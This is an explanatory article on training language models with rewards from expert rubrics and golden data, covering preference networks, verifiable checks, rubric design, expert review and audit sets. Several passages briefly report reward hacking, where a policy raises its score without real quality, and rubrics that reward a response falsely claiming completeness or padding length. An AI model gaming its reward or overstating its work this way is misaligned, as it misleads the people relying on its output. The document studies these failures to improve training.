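# Training language models on rewards built from expert rubrics and golden data

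## What rubrics, golden data and reward models are

Reinforcement learning from rubrics trains language models on tasks where no program can check the result, such as giving medical advice or planning a research project. For each prompt, experts (or a language model working from material that experts approved) write a rubric, which is a list of things a good response should contain and errors it should avoid. Each item on the list is a criterion. A language model called the judge, or in some papers the verifier or grader, then reads a response and decides which criteria it meets. A weighted count of those decisions is the score that developers use to train another model. The method takes most of its techniques from two older methods, training on human comparisons and training on exact checks.

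### How a score changes a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its parameters determine how likely each possible next token is. Developers first train the model to continue existing text, then to imitate example answers until it replies to questions in a usable form. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also known as the RLHF Book, describes it as a loop. Developers take prompts typical of the work the model should do well, sample several responses to each, score them, and adjust the parameters to make the tokens of the better responses more likely. They then repeat these steps with the updated model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward.

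Suppose the policy writes four replies to one question, and they score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The update makes replies like the first somewhat more probable and replies like the last somewhat less probable. Real runs are larger. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, used about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 responses each time a prompt came up in training. Like much of the work on rubrics, it used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt.

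Unlike imitating example answers, this does not require anyone to write the ideal response. Someone or something only has to score the responses the policy has written. The drawback is that the policy learns about quality only from the reward. If a careful answer and a careless one receive the same reward, the update does not favor the careful one, even if the difference would be obvious to a physician.

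### Three sources of the score

The oldest of the three is a network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe at OpenAI. They showed paid evaluators pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. From a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons they trained a network that takes a post and one summary and returns a number, r. Training fitted the gap between two summaries' numbers to the odds of a human choice:

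P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. The team then used r as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time when the policy had 1.3 billion parameters. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate example summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

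A preference network of this kind can score nearly anything that people can compare, including tone and readability, without anyone having to define what makes one response better. That is its main attraction because, as Lambert explains, developers cannot write human preferences down as an exact function to optimize. But the network gives no reasons for its scores, and Gunjal and colleagues point out that these tend to depend too much on length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who did the comparing. Stiennon and colleagues found a modest effect of length in their own results. After they corrected for it, evaluators still preferred their larger model's summaries about 65 percent of the time. The network is also limited by what the raters know. Most people can tell a clear summary from a muddled one, but someone without medical training who compares two answers about drug doses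 may well pick the better-written one.

Exact checks avoid these problems where they apply. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Tulu 3* (2024). A fixed program checks the response and gives it a set reward if it is correct and zero if it is not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes typical checks. In mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a box, where a simple rule can compare it with the known solution. In programming, a compiler helps test the code. DeepSeek's researchers used no neural reward models in this training because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without achieving the quality that the reward stands for.

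An exact check judges only whether the final answer matches the reference, so a muddled explanation earns full marks if the answer is right. Many questions also have no final answer that can be checked this way. Gunjal and colleagues note that researchers have applied verifiable rewards to medicine through multiple-choice questions. Patients' questions, however, don't come with answer options.

The remaining option is a judge with a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which every prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and a formula combines these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. The reward can cover several qualities at once, such as accuracy, completeness and safety, and it records where a response lost points. Gunjal and colleagues call this a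 middle ground between exact checks and human preferences. They add that an exact check is mathematically a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can check.

*Autorubric* (2026), a paper on rubric-based evaluation, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. Anyone can see which criterion a response lost points on, but no program can confirm that the judge was right to withhold them. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the rubric score as a proxy that can diverge from actual quality.

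Papers disagree about what to call a reward model. *Tulu 3* uses the term for a trained network, which its verification program replaces. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also applies it to rule-based checks, and *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of the field, counts judges with rubrics as one family of reward models among several. For work on rubrics, it is practical to define a reward model broadly, as anything that turns a prompt and a response into a number for training. This covers both a trained network and a judge that a developer has only prompted with a rubric. Developers can change a rubric by editing its text, but to change what a preference network rewards, they generally have to collect new comparisons and train it again. Editing the rubric may not correct reading habits that the judge learned in its own training.

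### A rubric for one medical question

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 68. Twenty minutes ago one side of his face drooped and his speech went slurred. It seems to be easing now. What should we do?" These are signs of a possible stroke, and a physician might write four criteria for the reply.

| | Criterion: the response... | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tells the user to call emergency services immediately | Essential | 1.0 |
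| 2 | tells the user to note when the symptoms began and to give that time to the medical team | Important | 0.7 |
| 3 | explains that some stroke treatments work only in the first hours | Optional | 0.3 |
| 4 | avoids suggesting aspirin before a brain scan has ruled out bleeding | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The categories and weights come from Gunjal and colleagues. They phrase pitfalls positively, so a response meets the criterion by avoiding the error. Their medical rubrics average about seven or eight criteria and can be far more technical. One rubric, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

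If the reply is "That sounds like a stroke. Call an ambulance now, and give him an aspirin while you wait," the judge should mark criterion 1 as met and the other three as unmet. The reply then earns 1.0 of a possible 2.9, or about 0.34. Without the aspirin it would earn 1.9, or about 0.66, so training would favor that version. A preference network might well rank the two replies in the same order, but you couldn't tell from its scores that the aspirin was the reason. An exact check couldn't score either reply, because there is no single correct wording.

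The rubric scores only what it lists. A reply that meets all four criteria still scores 1.0 if it adds a false claim about blood pressure pills or doesn't mention the ambulance until its tenth paragraph. People can also disagree about whether a reply meets a listed criterion. If a reply advises the family to "get help right away", a lenient judge may mark criterion 1 as met, while a physician may say that a worried son could read those words as advice to ring the family doctor.

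### Two kinds of golden data

Settling disputes like that one requires a standard, and developers call the expert-approved material they use for this "golden data." The term covers both reference answers and expert grades. A reference answer is a response that experts wrote or approved as a model of good work, such as a neurologist's paragraph answering the stroke question. An expert grade is an expert's verdict on a given response, such as the neurologist's ruling that "get help right away" does not meet criterion 1.

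Gunjal and colleagues use the first kind, which they call "golden reference answers", as the basis on which a language model writes rubrics. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a guide for companies, recommends data of the same kind, a "golden set" that pairs dozens of example inputs with the outputs that a firm's experts want. The guide treats checking automated graders as a separate job, in which a domain expert regularly audits them for accuracy and so produces expert grades. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise compared strong judges with human graders in medicine and science before relying on those judges as a reference.

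Reference answers and expert grades can't replace each other. A reference answer shows what a good reply contains. Expert grades can show that a judge is too lenient, which a reference answer can't do by itself, but the graded replies may not include any worth imitating.

The term "golden" can also be an overstatement. In one of the training methods that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the reference answers came from experts or from stronger language models. Relying on a single reference answer can also turn a suggestion into a requirement. The reference answer gave the bicarbonate dose above as a prudent starting amount, but the rubric made it an essential criterion, so a physician who would defend a different starting dose can't earn those points.

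### How rubrics became rewards

Rubrics come from education. Teachers and examiners who grade on overall impression are prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how they judge everything else. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, scoring separate dimensions was meant to make graders more consistent and their feedback more precise.

Language model developers began with overall impressions rather than written criteria. The 2020 summarization work had people choose the better of two texts, and the same approach became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the company Anthropic, introduced written standards in *Constitutional AI*. They objected that nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of human preference labels, and tried to replace the labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles.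 A language model picked which of two responses better fitted a principle. Those choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, were used to train a preference network that supplied the reward, so the principles shaped the reward only indirectly. The principles were also general. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution, whose criteria are fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, from a prompt-specific rubric, whose criteria are fixed in light of it.

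OpenAI researchers came closer to the present method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model decided which propositions were true, and a fitted formula turned its answers into a reward, which the researchers combined with a separate reward for helpfulness. The approach had most of the parts of rubric training but applied them to safety behavior rather than expert knowledge.

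Two developments then made the wider use attractive. Verifiable rewards worked well in mathematics and code, which left open what to use in other domains, and language models had become good enough to act as judges. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the same subject, Lambert dates the second development to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the rise of rubrics to late 2024 and 2025. Lower cost also helped. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, and a label from a model costs less than a cent.

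HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, introduced physician-written rubrics for evaluation in 2025. In the middle of that year, Gunjal and colleagues used prompt-specific rubrics as the reward for training models in medicine and science. Few collections of human-written rubrics existed in either field, so language models wrote most of the rubrics in their study, using reference answers as a substitute for expert input.

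## Writing a rubric with experts

When experts write the criteria themselves, developers need a procedure that many people can follow with similar results. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the one its authors use at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They used it to build ComplexConstraints, a collection of demanding written instructions with 75 public prompts for testing models and 1,000 separate prompts for training them. Surge has a commercial interest in expert rubrics, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated which design choices produced their results. Their rules are practitioners' advice rather than tested findings, and other groups do some things differently.

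### From a prompt to a draft

A domain expert first writes a prompt that resembles real professional work. Business writing makes up 39 percent of the training set and scheduling 22 percent, and the rest ranges from sorting data to creative writing. The expert packs many requirements into one request, including some that apply only under certain conditions and some that a sensible reader would infer. The expert also writes a reference response. A trial run with a strong model then shows whether the prompt is hard enough. The prompt should still be possible to satisfy, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt that every response fails.

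Before drafting any criteria, rubric writers read several model responses and restate what the user wants and why. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, one user wants to get better at Spanish but also gives a fluent summary of a Spanish-language article on economics. A writer who takes the request literally will reward lists of beginner vocabulary, while one who notices how well the user already reads might require vocabulary and exercises at the level of the article. The mistake matters more in training than in a one-off test, because a policy that keeps earning points for beginner lists learns to answer the wording of a request and ignore its context.

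The author then writes 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, with a median of 19, against the reference response. Each criterion is labeled as explicit or implicit and as objective or subjective. In cases like the bicarbonate dose, other experts might defend a different answer. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for which a language model drafts the rubrics, has a useful rule for such cases: if a claim in the reference answer is debatable, the criterion should check the reasoning and not the specific conclusion.

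Researchers disagree about whether rubric writers should see model responses before they write. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid the responses from their annotators in *RubricBench*, a test of how well rubrics identify the better of two responses, so that nobody could shape a criterion around an answer they already liked. By contrast, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. Hiding the responses makes sense for a benchmark that compares two existing answers, but people writing rubrics for training also need to know which mistakes models make, and they can't learn that from the prompt alone.

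### How much one criterion should cover

Mehta and colleagues recommend that each criterion test the smallest *meaningful* unit. Guides to rubric writing usually say that each criterion should test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues think that applying this literally makes the reward worse. Suppose the correct advice is 5 milligrams of a certain drug twice a day. If the rubric has separate criteria for the drug, the dose and the frequency, a reply that recommends 50 milligrams twice a day gets two thirds of the credit despite recommending a tenfold overdose. If one criterion covers the whole instruction, the reply gets no credit. Mehta and colleagues warn that without this rule, training can favor confidently wrong responses that look much like correct ones.

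Criteria can also be too broad to grade reliably, so Surge breaks broad criteria into concrete parts. For factual points, it puts the answer in the criterion so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. The clinical benchmark above has the same rule. Its rubric writer should ask whether the response "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" (a blood measure of kidney function), not whether it mentions the creatinine value.

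The father with the drooping face and slurred speech shows what this involves. A physician's first attempt at a criterion might be "The response conveys the urgency of the situation." Another physician would know what that means, but a judge could reasonably accept "get help right away". The physician could replace it with these:

- The response tells the user to call emergency services now. Advice to "get help" or "see a doctor" does not count.
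- The response says that the call is still necessary even though the symptoms are easing.
- The instruction to call comes before any explanation of what a stroke is.

The rewritten criteria keep most of what the physician meant. They specify the action, require it to come first, and address the particular danger of this case, that the family may relax because the symptoms are fading. They don't measure whether the reply sounds urgent. A response could meet all three criteria in prose so flat that the son delays calling. A sentence on how quickly a stroke damages the brain might persuade him to hurry, but it would earn no credit. The physician could add a criterion for tone, but that would bring back some of the vagueness that the rewrite removed. Surge tests the wording of each criterion on a judge before using it.

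### Weights and errors to avoid

Experts also have to decide how much each criterion is worth. In HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' questions that OpenAI released in April 2026, a criterion can carry from −10 to +10 points, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians. Surge's training run on ComplexConstraints weighted every criterion equally. ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark from Alibaba with 30 criteria for each case, does the same, although Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) concede in *ClinConsensus* that equal weights do not reflect that some clinical errors are more serious than others. Equal weights also give too much influence to topics with many criteria. If six criteria concern layout and one concerns a drug interaction, layout counts six times as much as the interaction.

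Criteria for errors to avoid need particular care, because with the positive phrasing that Gunjal and colleagues use, a response can earn points without helping at all. On the four-item stroke rubric, a reply that says only "I can't help with that" avoids recommending aspirin and so earns 0.9 of 2.9 points, or 0.31. The reply that sends for an ambulance but also recommends aspirin gets only 0.34. HealthBench Professional instead uses negative points for harmful content. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), it divides the points a response earns by the total positive points available. Under that formula, turning the aspirin criterion into a penalty of 0.9 would bring the scores much closer to what a physician would want: 0 for the refusal, 0.05 for the ambulance with aspirin, and 0.5 for the ambulance alone.

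Penalties help only if the judge applies them correctly, however. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, once with positive criteria only and once with penalties added. The version without penalties scored higher on OpenAI's original HealthBench (66.2 against 63.2), even though HealthBench itself deducts points for errors. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the judge, which was often wrong about negative criteria. One comparison with one judge is weak grounds for leaving penalties for dangerous mistakes out of a medical rubric, but it does suggest that rubric writers should confirm that the judge can recognize an error before they attach a large penalty to it.

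### Review and consensus

At Surge, a second expert reviews each prompt and rubric independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators write separate rubrics for the same instruction. A senior reviewer then merged them, kept only the criteria that had consensus, and removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks based on electronic health records, has the strictest rule. Physicians from a panel of 11 approve or reject each proposed edit over several rounds, and a task enters the benchmark only with full approval.

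Surge's process keeps a criterion that only one expert thought of unless the reviewer objects, while the RubricBench process is likely to drop it. Dropping it removes personal quirks but could also remove a point that only the better-informed annotator knew. Writing two separate drafts does have an advantage, because a reviewer who starts from a finished rubric can easily overlook what is missing.

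HealthBench uses consensus differently. Its physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, most of them for one particular conversation. It also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, covering matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care, when to ask for more context and how much to hedge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found only 30 distinct wordings among them. The newsletter AI News reports that a consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it was appropriate there. OpenAI labels the resulting subset "Validated by 2+ physicians"; when there are only two, both must agree. Physicians who agree that a criterion belongs in the rubric may still disagree about whether a given reply meets it.

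Consensus criteria are more trustworthy than one physician's list, but they distinguish less well between models. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2 percent on all of HealthBench and the older GPT-4o scored 32.0, a gap of 35 points. On the consensus subset they scored 95.7 and 88.7, a gap of only 7, because even the weaker model usually does what nearly every physician would ask for. A strong policy would therefore have little to learn from a reward made only of consensus criteria.

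For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI sought consensus on rubrics that physicians wrote for single cases. OpenMFM describes three phases. In the first, a physician creates a conversation with the model, writes the rubric and rates the response from 1 to 7. In the second, another physician reviews the example for realism, difficulty and rubric quality. In the third, adjudication settles ambiguities and confirms that the material is clinically accurate and relevant. At least three physicians examine every example. The benchmark has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates, with contributions from 190 physicians in 50 countries. About a third of the tasks come from physicians trying to make the model fail, and OpenAI overrepresented difficult cases by a factor of about 3.5.

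Each ClinConsensus rubric combines shared and case-specific criteria. Zheng and colleagues drew the shared criteria from a bank of 73, which covers areas such as safety, communication and compliance with local regulations. Physicians wrote the rest for each case, and about 42 percent of all criteria appear in only one case. A pilot showed that short rubrics missed core content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team settled on 30. A physician other than its author reviewed each case, and senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening.

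### Generic, prompt-specific and machine-written rubrics

A fixed generic rubric takes experts the least work, since they write it once and developers apply it to every prompt. It works only if, as Shan and Shao put it, global principles transfer across inputs. A general criterion about safe medical advice doesn't specify that the danger is aspirin in one conversation and a missed pregnancy in the next. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human rubrics at several levels of detail and found that those written for the specific query identified the better response more accurately.

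Some rubrics compromise between the two. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses five dimensions for every patient, reusable templates for each phase of care, and criteria for the individual patient, with an average of 18.8 criteria per task. Templates mean experts don't have to write each rubric from scratch, but somebody still has to supply the details of each case.

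Prompt-specific rubrics take a lot of expert time. ClinConsensus needed 141 physicians for 2,500 cases. HealthBench Professional needed 190 for 525, partly because only about one candidate in 29 reached the final set. These rubrics can also require more than experts would write themselves. OpenAI had physicians in the relevant specialties answer the HealthBench Professional tasks with unlimited time and web access but no AI, and their answers scored 43.7 out of 100. For ClinConsensus, physicians answered 285 cases and an independent group of physicians graded the answers. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria.

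Some of those answers were no doubt incomplete. But busy specialists also leave things out on purpose, and a list that several careful people have assembled will contain points that none of them would include in a single reply. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a case no credit until the answer meets 10 criteria, the number that physicians typically met. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which discourages models from writing at great length to cover the list. Without a correction like these, a training reward would push the policy toward answers longer and more exhaustive than the experts' own.

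Language models can write far more rubrics than people can, and RubricBench measures how much worse those rubrics are than human ones. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. They favored difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Each judge model picked a winner with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would pick the better response half the time.

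| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across the seven judges that Zhang and colleagues compared in this way, human rubrics were 22 to 28 points more accurate than the judges' own. The difference was largest on safety prompts, where one method using Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3 percent with its own rubrics and 91.3 percent with human ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with two human criteria picked at random, but stayed below 60 percent however many rubrics it generated for itself.

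Most of the problems came from the choice of criteria in the machine-written rubrics. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries to the format of MongoDB, another database, and to "handle all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the response to admit this and to define which queries it would support. The machine-written rubric required a particular software library and programming style, and treated "all the cases" as a requirement to meet. It therefore favored a response that falsely claimed to be complete over one that admitted its limits. Another user asked, without giving an interest rate, what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the machine-written one rewarded correct arithmetic on an invented rate of 3 percent.

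Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria directly against the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76 percent of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't list it. The accuracy figures are harder to dismiss, because the annotators had not seen the responses and so couldn't have fitted their criteria to the preferred one. The accuracy gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, though, and may also be smaller for models newer than those in the table.

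In RubricHub, Li and colleagues tried to write better rubrics without experts, producing them for about 110,000 prompts. They noticed that a model that sees only the prompt tends to write criteria that are generic, invented or unconnected to what responses contain, a problem they call "rubric drift". To prevent this, they gave the model a reference response and a set of principles for good rubrics. They then merged drafts from several models so that no single model's preferences would dominate. Finally, a model compared two excellent responses and added criteria for whatever made an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles an unusual input.

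Each stage raised the HealthBench score of the 14-billion-parameter model they trained on the resulting medical rubrics. The score was 60.9 with rubrics that one model had written without these stages. It rose to 63.8 after adding the reference response and principles, to 65.0 after adding several models, and to 66.2 after adding the harder criteria. The project's guidelines recommend 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, but the finished rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30.

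These results are compatible with RubricBench. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, which Li and colleagues blame for rubric drift, so part of the gap may come from missing information rather than poor judgment. But Li and colleagues compared their rubrics only with other machine-written ones, and a reference response won't always show that a request is impossible or lacks a crucial fact. A little human input may narrow the gap. CheckEval recovered more of the human criteria than any other generation method in RubricBench, though it still missed nearly half. It starts from broad criteria that people have selected, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably why it did best.

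## Collecting golden data and dividing it by use

RubricHub used reference responses to keep machine-written criteria close to what a good answer contains. Developers can use expert material in several other ways, and they should decide how they will use it before they collect any. This is because writing reference answers and grading other people's answers are different tasks for an expert, and developers can't test a judge on items they have already used to tune it.

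### What developers do with expert material

The most direct way to use a reference answer is to fine-tune the policy to reproduce the expert's text token by token. Alternatively, the policy writes its own answer and a judge rates it against the reference, typically from 1 to 10. A language model can also turn the reference into a rubric, which the judge then uses to rate the policy's answer without the reference.

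The bicarbonate question that Gunjal and colleagues used shows how a reference becomes a rubric. The reference answer calculates the patient's full requirement (40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents), then recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. From this, a model wrote separate criteria for the formula, the arithmetic, the recommended dose and the reason for a partial correction. Other references contain much less. The whole reference answer to one chemistry question in the same study is a sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria is based on that sentence. Another requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question. A rubric like this contains very little expert judgment, even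 though it started from a reference answer.

Expert grades are mainly useful for improving the judge. Developers can fine-tune the judge on them, put some in its prompt as examples, or rewrite the prompt wherever its verdicts differ from the experts'. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), a study from the freelancing platform Upwork, tested an option that takes less work, which is to leave the judge unchanged and fit a conversion from its scores to the human scale. If a judge gives fives where people mostly give fours, the conversion lowers them. Most of the 17 conversion methods in the study made the scores more accurate, but they didn't improve how the judge ranked responses. That limits their value for training with GRPO, because a judge that scores the worse of two answers higher will still do so after the conversion.

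The remaining use is auditing. Developers keep an audit set of expert-graded responses away from the judge until they have finished tuning it.

### Where the expert signal enters

Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these uses directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in six ways, using about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and tested each version on 1,000 others. In the three rubric methods, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

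| Training method | Expert material | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference answers | Answers, as text to copy | 20.4% |
| Judge rates from 1 to 10 | None | 23.9% |
| Judge rates against a reference | Answers, shown to the judge | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, no references | None | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | Criteria | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, with references | Answers, shown to the rubric writer | 35.9% |

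Imitation scored lowest, below even a judge with no reference answer or rubric. Showing that judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and giving it instead a rubric that a model had written without a reference added about as much, 8.1. When the model also saw the reference while writing the rubric, the score rose by another 3.9 points, so expert answers helped most when used to write rubrics. Physicians' own criteria did no better, which suggests that a developer with few physician hours could use them for answers and have a model write the rubrics.

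The result also fits the suspicion that machine-written rubrics did badly in RubricBench partly because the models writing them had no reference answer. The rubric writer matters too. In a related test by Gunjal and colleagues, the policy reached 34.2 percent with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references, close to the result for human rubrics. A stronger model could apparently make up for part of the missing reference answer.

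The smaller differences in the table don't establish a ranking. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the gap is 0.3 points. The 1.1-point gap between human rubrics and the best machine-written ones could also disappear with another policy or another training run. A larger policy might already meet most of the criteria in a machine-written rubric, and would then need ones that only a specialist would think of.

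The benchmark may also have favored some methods. HealthBench suits policies that have learned to cover a list of criteria, and it tends to score lower the concise answers that a physician might write and that imitation would teach. Imitation might do better if physicians compared the answers directly, but neither test shows whether patients would be better off.

### A gold set of expert grades

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected expert grades for *ELBench*, a benchmark of language models for education. They sampled 300 responses, 100 from each of three kinds of task: redirecting a student's harmful request, teaching (for example, explaining a concept or planning a lesson), and producing material such as feedback on a student's work. They balanced the sample across models and across the range of scores, so that it included weak, middling and strong answers.

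The experts first graded shared examples to agree on how to read the rubric. Three of them then graded each response independently and double-blind. The gold grade is the median of the three, and the experts met to resolve disagreements. If the grades are 2, 4 and 4, the median is 4, so the single outlying grade doesn't change the result. But the expert who gave the 2 may have spotted an error that the others missed, and without a discussion the gold grade wouldn't reflect it.

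Jiang and colleagues' annotators had advanced degrees in computer science or education technology and experience in fields such as educational assessment. Classroom teachers might have graded differently, especially on whether a lesson plan would work with a class of thirty children.

The team used the 300 grades to choose a judge. Of five candidate models, Qwen3.6 agreed most closely with the experts on all three kinds of task, and it agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

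### Keeping the audit set separate

ELBench used the same 300 responses to choose its judge and to calculate that judge's reported agreement with experts. The best of several candidates on one test has usually been somewhat lucky with those particular items, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. The overstatement is probably small here, because ELBench compared only five candidates and the winner, Qwen3.6, led on every kind of task.

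It can be much larger when developers keep rewriting a judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a common loop in which the judge scores items that experts have already labeled, and developers study the mismatches, change the judge's prompt and run it again. The paper reports six rounds of this, and none of its test suites has more than 100 cases. Suppose a judge accepts "get help right away" as advice to call an ambulance, and a developer adds a line to the prompt that rules out this phrase. The judge now handles that item correctly, but it may still accept "have someone look at him soon". Agreement on the tuning items rises whether or not the judge has improved in general, so only new items can show whether it has.

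Developers therefore have to divide their expert grades. Subasic and colleagues set aside 30 percent of their data and never fitted a conversion to it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats expert labels as a limited supply, so labels used to adjust the judges are no longer available for checking them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a stricter procedure at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. They tune each judge on one gold set and keep a separate test set. They also fix the grading standards before tuning the judge, so that nobody can raise agreement by changing what the labels mean. Most of the experts who grade the gold set did not help write those standards.

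A random split of the responses can still leak information. If two answers to the same prompt fall on opposite sides of the split, a developer who tunes the judge on the first has already adapted it to the facts that determine how the second should be graded. It is safer to split by prompt or by source document.

Developers choose audit items according to what they want to learn. A balanced sample like ELBench's, or one full of difficult cases, is good for finding a judge's mistakes but makes them look more or less common than they are. To estimate the true average score, developers need a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the judge need not be unbiased, because developers can use human labels to estimate its average error and correct for it. If a judge gives 5,000 responses an average score of 0.80, and experts who regrade a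 random 100 of them score those 0.10 lower on average, the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 0.70. This correction improves the estimate of the policy's quality, but the judge would still make the same mistakes if it supplied the training reward.

### Published writing as golden data

Developers don't always have to commission expert material. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used writing that experts had already published in their Meta technical report, *Aligning Autoresearch*. Novaknown's news account, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), reports that when the work first appeared in September 2026, Meta's Jason Weston claimed it had "solved the AI slop problem". "Slop" means fluent but poor machine-written text.

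The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements of about the same length. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Depending on the writer and judge, the judges preferred the model's version to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons. When the judges scored each section with machine-written rubrics, the model's version won every time.

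Much of this is due to the rubrics, which tended to list a paper's claims, methods and results. A replacement introduction that summarized the whole paper therefore scored well, while the original lost points for details its author had deliberately left out. Converting the judge's scores to a human scale would not have helped, because the judge ranked the replacement above the original.

The Meta team treated the expert's original version as better than its replacement and changed the grading until the original scored higher. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the originals' scores relative to the replacements'. The team needed only 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers used for tuning and five for validation. On the validation papers, the originals went from 4.2 points behind the replacements to as much as 2.76 points ahead.

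No expert graded these pairs. The team knew only who had written each version, so the rubrics could have ended up rewarding signs of human authorship instead of quality. To prevent this, Li and colleagues told the revising model to avoid "superficial tells". They also compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. Well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, average ones 0.95 higher and poorly written ones 0.37 higher. We would expect this order if the rubrics measured quality, but even the poorly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6. It may write worse sections than those humans did, or the rubrics may give some credit for sounding human.

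The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on rewards from the new rubrics. The model's score for paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6, as judged by GPT-5.6 with human writing set at 10. A similar method raised the score for stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but for Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0. The team thinks the Wikipedia gain was small partly because the training judge was too weak.

Human evaluation was limited to 38 blind comparisons, all judged by the researchers who developed the method. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. This is decent evidence that training improved the model, but none of the comparisons included the expert originals, so the claim that the model's paper sections come close to human quality depends entirely on model-graded rubrics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained a smaller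 model and tested it on creative writing, had a more substantial human evaluation, in which three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each. They preferred the trained model 70.5 percent of the time, though again only over its untrained version.

### How golden data age, and how many items are enough

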